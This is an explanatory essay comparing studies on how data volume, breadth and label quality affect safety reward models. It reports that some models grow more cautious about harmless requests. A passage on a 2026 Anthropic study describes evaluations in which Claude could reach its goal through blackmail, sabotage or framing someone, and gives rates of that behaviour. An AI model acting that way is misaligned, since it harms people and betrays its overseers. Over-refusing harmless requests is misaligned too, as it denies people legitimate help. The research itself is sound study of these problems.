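As its weekly batches of comparisons came in, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy was still rising at the end, when Meta had more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own and 2.9 million including public data. Larger models also did better with the same amount of data.

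Meta kept the public datasets even after its own had grown much larger than most of them. It saw no loss of accuracy, and thought the public data might help the reward model generalise better and leave fewer weaknesses for the chatbot to exploit. The second benefit is plausible because the chatbot's answers can drift during training towards kinds that a narrow dataset never covered.

The safety reward model's training mix included 10% helpfulness data, which helped it rank pairs of safe answers. This data added breadth, but it was also partly relevant, because choosing between two safe answers presumably often means choosing the more useful one.

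Meta's results are good evidence for collecting more in-domain data, but weaker evidence for volume in general, because each new batch also contained answers from newer versions of the model. Another million comparisons from elsewhere might have added much less. Meta also didn't publish the accuracy of its reward models without the public data, so the expected benefits of breadth remained untested.

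### Fifteen million votes from a forum

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on a very large amount of less relevant data. They built 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by treating the reply with more net votes as the better one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured how pairwise loss on other preference tests changed as the training data grew.

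| Kind of test | Effect of more forum data |
|---|---|
| Answers with deliberate flaws | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Maths, code and factual questions | Steady improvement in the largest model, little or none in the others |
| General preferences of people or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement |
| Harmful requests | Improvement, then a plateau |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Worse results late in training |

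More data therefore made the reward models better, up to a point, at recognising real harm, but it also made them more cautious about harmless requests. As training went on, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss rose on the harmlessness part of RMB, a benchmark that includes both harmful and harmless requests. Forum votes probably contain few comparisons between a refusal and a helpful answer, so even millions of them may not teach a reward model when to refuse.

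The subject of the forum data mattered little. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. It scored 76.7 on RMB with pairs from across StackExchange and 75.0 with pairs from only its mathematics site. The scores were lower with pairs from Quora (66.1) and Reddit (59.5). These forums differ in both their answers and their voting habits, so we can't tell which explains the lower scores. The small gap between the two StackExchange scores fits the earlier finding that reward models can generalise well to a new subject when other parts of the domain stay similar.

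Forum training also helped as a first step before training on ordinary preference data, but it did not reliably improve safety scores. Adding it before 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench's safety section from 90.7 to 94.5. Adding it before 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback lowered the score from 91.8 to 89.5. For the largest model, forum training changed this score by at most 1.5 points.

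In the same experiments, training on a larger preference dataset sometimes gave worse safety results than training on a smaller one. Without forum training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 on RMB's harmlessness test after learning from HelpSteer2, but only 62.9 after learning from an 800,000-pair mixture that included safety data. These scores are adjusted for answer length and formatting. The unadjusted scores are 68.4 and 66.8, so the size of the gap depends largely on the style adjustment. The datasets also differ in content and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

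### Forty million public pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Simply pooling public data did not work well. They trained reward models on each of 39 public datasets separately and on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

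Two of the 39 datasets were versions of the same mixture, one with safety data and one without. The version with safety data averaged 68.9 and the other 66.2. The whole gain came from benchmarks that test safety among other things:

| Benchmark | Without safety data | With safety data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 64.4 | 73.5 | +9.1 |
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 84.9 | +5.7 |
| RMB | 63.4 | 66.8 | +3.4 |
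| RewardBench 2 | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| PPE Preference (no safety section) | 65.8 | 66.2 | +0.4 |
| PPE Correctness (no safety section) | 63.4 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
| JudgeBench (no safety section) | 65.7 | 63.6 | −2.1 |

The datasets' names suggest that the safety pairs were only about one fortieth of the larger mixture. If so, adding a small number of relevant pairs achieved what hundreds of thousands of other pairs had not.

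Liu and colleagues made the public pairs much more useful by checking their labels. Over eight rounds, people verified a small part of the data, using search engines and language models to check facts. The current reward model then ranked the responses in each verified pair. For each pair the model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the public pool. It fetched fewer for pairs the model got right with little confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples.

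An early version of the project compared different treatments of the pairs collected in this way. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Treatment | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

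Training on data filtered with human guidance gave a score 6.8 points higher than training on the unfiltered data, even though the filtered set was smaller. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the score, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million available at that stage, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

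Relevant pairs can evidently be of little use if their labels are unreliable. Searching for pairs like the reward model's mistakes is a way to find relevant data, and all four treatments seem to have used pairs found this way. Yet with the original labels, the score rose by only 2.2 points.

Human labels weren't automatically better either. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when people also had written criteria for each pair and fact-checking tools.

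The finished 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million filtered pairs, also did better on safety than an earlier Skywork model of the same size, but the gain varied by test. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, where there was little room for improvement, the score rose from 93.3 to 96.7. On RMB's harmlessness test, which requires choosing the best of several answers, it rose from 56.8 to 82.8.

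These gains combine the effects of volume, breadth and better labels. Some of the gain on RMB could also come from similarities between the rules used to label the benchmark and the training data. GPT-4 rated the benchmark's answers using criteria written for each prompt, and the Skywork team gave GPT-4o and other models similar criteria for labelling the training pairs.

### Separating size from label quality

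The earlier *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) varied these factors more systematically, training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different amounts of data from four public datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, doubling the training data helped most for PKU-SafeRLHF, with an average gain of 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. On RewardBench tasks, more data often brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score.

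On RewardBench's safety tasks, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, but most of HH-RLHF is about helpfulness. If the 140,000 pairs were a random sample, only about 36,000 concerned harmlessness, so HH-RLHF supplied roughly four times as much relevant data.

The result also seems to conflict with Le and colleagues' finding that PKU-SafeRLHF was the weakest of three safety datasets, but they used a different benchmark, a newer language model and only the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. A dataset can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the target and what it is compared with.

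Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random and concluded that this does little harm to reward models until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. Their safety results are less reassuring, because with 30% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels reversed, the models kept between 85% and 94% of their best accuracy. A reward model that had been 80% accurate would fall to between 68% and 76%.

Wrong labels also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. With more wrong labels, the reward models' confidence moved towards 50%, so the score differences that a policy learns from shrank.

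Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compared the original human labels on random samples from HH-RLHF with new labels for the same examples, based on written safety rules. For each pair of answers, a small model picked five rules from a list of 100, favouring rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differed most. Llama3-70B then rated both answers under these rules, and the one with the higher average rating became the preferred answer.

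The table gives accuracy in percent on the safety section of RewardBench, averaged over two samples of each size. The last two columns show two of the section's five subsets. "Do Not Answer" contains questions a chatbot should refuse, and "XSTest, should respond" contains the safe prompts from XSTest.

| Pairs | Labels | All safety tests | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
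| 1,000 | Rules | 93.6 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | Human | 92.4 | 76.1 | 95.8 |
| 2,000 | Rules | 93.5 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| 2,000 | Human | 92.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2 | 72.8 | 94.0 |

Using five times as much data barely changed the overall score with the rule-based labels and lowered it by 1.2 points with the human labels. Changing the labels raised the score by 1.0 to 2.5 points. There were only two samples of each size, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

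The high scores with only 1,000 pairs probably reflect the strength of the starting model. Li and colleagues built their main reward model from a Skywork model that already scored 92.7, and training it on 1,000 of their own rule-labelled pairs raised the score to 95.1. A reward model trained from scratch might gain far more from additional data.

Compared with the human labels, the rule-based labels made the reward model more accurate on harmful prompts but less accurate on harmless ones, and the gap on harmless prompts appeared at every dataset size. About a third of the prompts in this test are harmless. With 5,000 pairs, the human labels would have scored higher overall if that share had been above roughly 58%. The human labels might therefore have been the better choice for ordinary use, where most requests are harmless.

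Whether a label is good depends on the target's rule, so even careful, consistent labels can teach a reward model the wrong balance between refusing and helping.

### Data that is too narrow

The worst of the 39 public datasets in the Skywork comparison was a safety dataset of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and red-teaming data. The reward model trained on it averaged 44.8 across the seven benchmarks, more than ten points below the next lowest. On PPE Preference, which consists of people's choices between chatbot answers, it picked the preferred answer 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. It may have learned to favour brief or evasive answers, which people dislike when the request is harmless.

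Not all safety data has this effect. WildGuardMix, which covers both harmless and harmful prompts, produced an average of 63.0. Developers who use a separate reward model for helpfulness may accept poor results on general questions. But a safety reward model still has to score answers to harmless prompts, and a dataset without such prompts doesn't cover that part of its task.

Training on narrow data can also make a test less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which applies to reward models only by analogy because the model being trained was a policy. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The researchers compared training on similar situations with training on conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical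 dilemma.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, acceptable answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, answers that explain Claude's values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

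Training on similar situations lowered the rate on the tests but not on separate automated audits of Claude's behaviour. Training on the advice data, which looked much less like the tests, produced the same test result with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and the resulting model did better on the audits. The original tests alone would not have revealed this difference.

The quality of the advice answers was crucial, because without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the advice data left the rate at 19%. The advice and the tests also both required weighing a goal against an ethical limit, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar data is better in itself. For a reward model, the equivalent of the advice data would be preference pairs that teach the right distinction in several settings, instead of many near-copies of one test.

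Kutasov and colleagues tried using the scores of Anthropic's preference model, its general reward model, to select training answers for the similar situations. This worked even worse than asking a language model to remove the bad answers. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. At the time, most of Anthropic's training data for harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, not tasks in which Claude used tools on its own.

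### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

None of these studies compared different ways of spending a fixed budget for a safety reward model. Any advice on how to divide the budget is therefore inferred from separate experiments, most of which did not focus on safety.

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-verified preference pair cost them between $0.10 and $0.70. For planning, they assume $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for one labelled by AI with human examples and $0.01 for one that passes through automatic filtering. Their sample plan exceeds its $50,000 budget, because 50,000 human-verified pairs and 500,000 AI-labelled pairs already use all the money and the plan also includes several million automatically filtered pairs. A split of 40,000, 400,000 and one million would fit the budget.

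A sensible first purchase is a test set from the target, including harmless prompts, borderline cases and some material unlike anything planned for training. At $0.50 each, 2,000 pairs would cost $1,000, or 2% of that budget. Without such a test set, a developer can't tell whether to buy more pairs, different pairs or better labels next. Public data costs nothing to label, so it makes sense to include it and then use the test set to check whether removing any of it helps.

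The next priority is probably to have people check the labels on preference pairs from the target domain that the current reward model gets wrong or ranks with little confidence. These pairs can be used directly for training and as examples for an AI labeller. Choosing only apparent mistakes would be risky because some will be labelling errors, and the selected pairs may not represent the target domain as a whole.

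Better labels can justify a higher price. Under the information argument for closely matched answers, a pair carries 36% as much information as a clean one if 20% of labels are randomly wrong, and 81% as much if 5% are. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% therefore justifies paying up to 2.25 times as much per pair. The calculation doesn't cover consistent errors, so buyers should check a sample against the target's rules before placing a large order.

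The returns from more target pairs also shrink. If each doubling adds about the same accuracy, as the average gains for PKU-SafeRLHF suggest, going from 10,000 to 20,000 human-verified pairs costs $5,000 at these prices, while going from 80,000 to 160,000 costs $40,000 for a similar gain. Well before 80,000 pairs, the money may be better spent on parts of the target that the data barely covers, such as harmless prompts that sound dangerous or conversations in a new format. Meta's 10% share of helpfulness data is a reasonable starting point for adding such breadth, but it comes from one mixture for one family of chatbots, and the right share for another target could be quite different.
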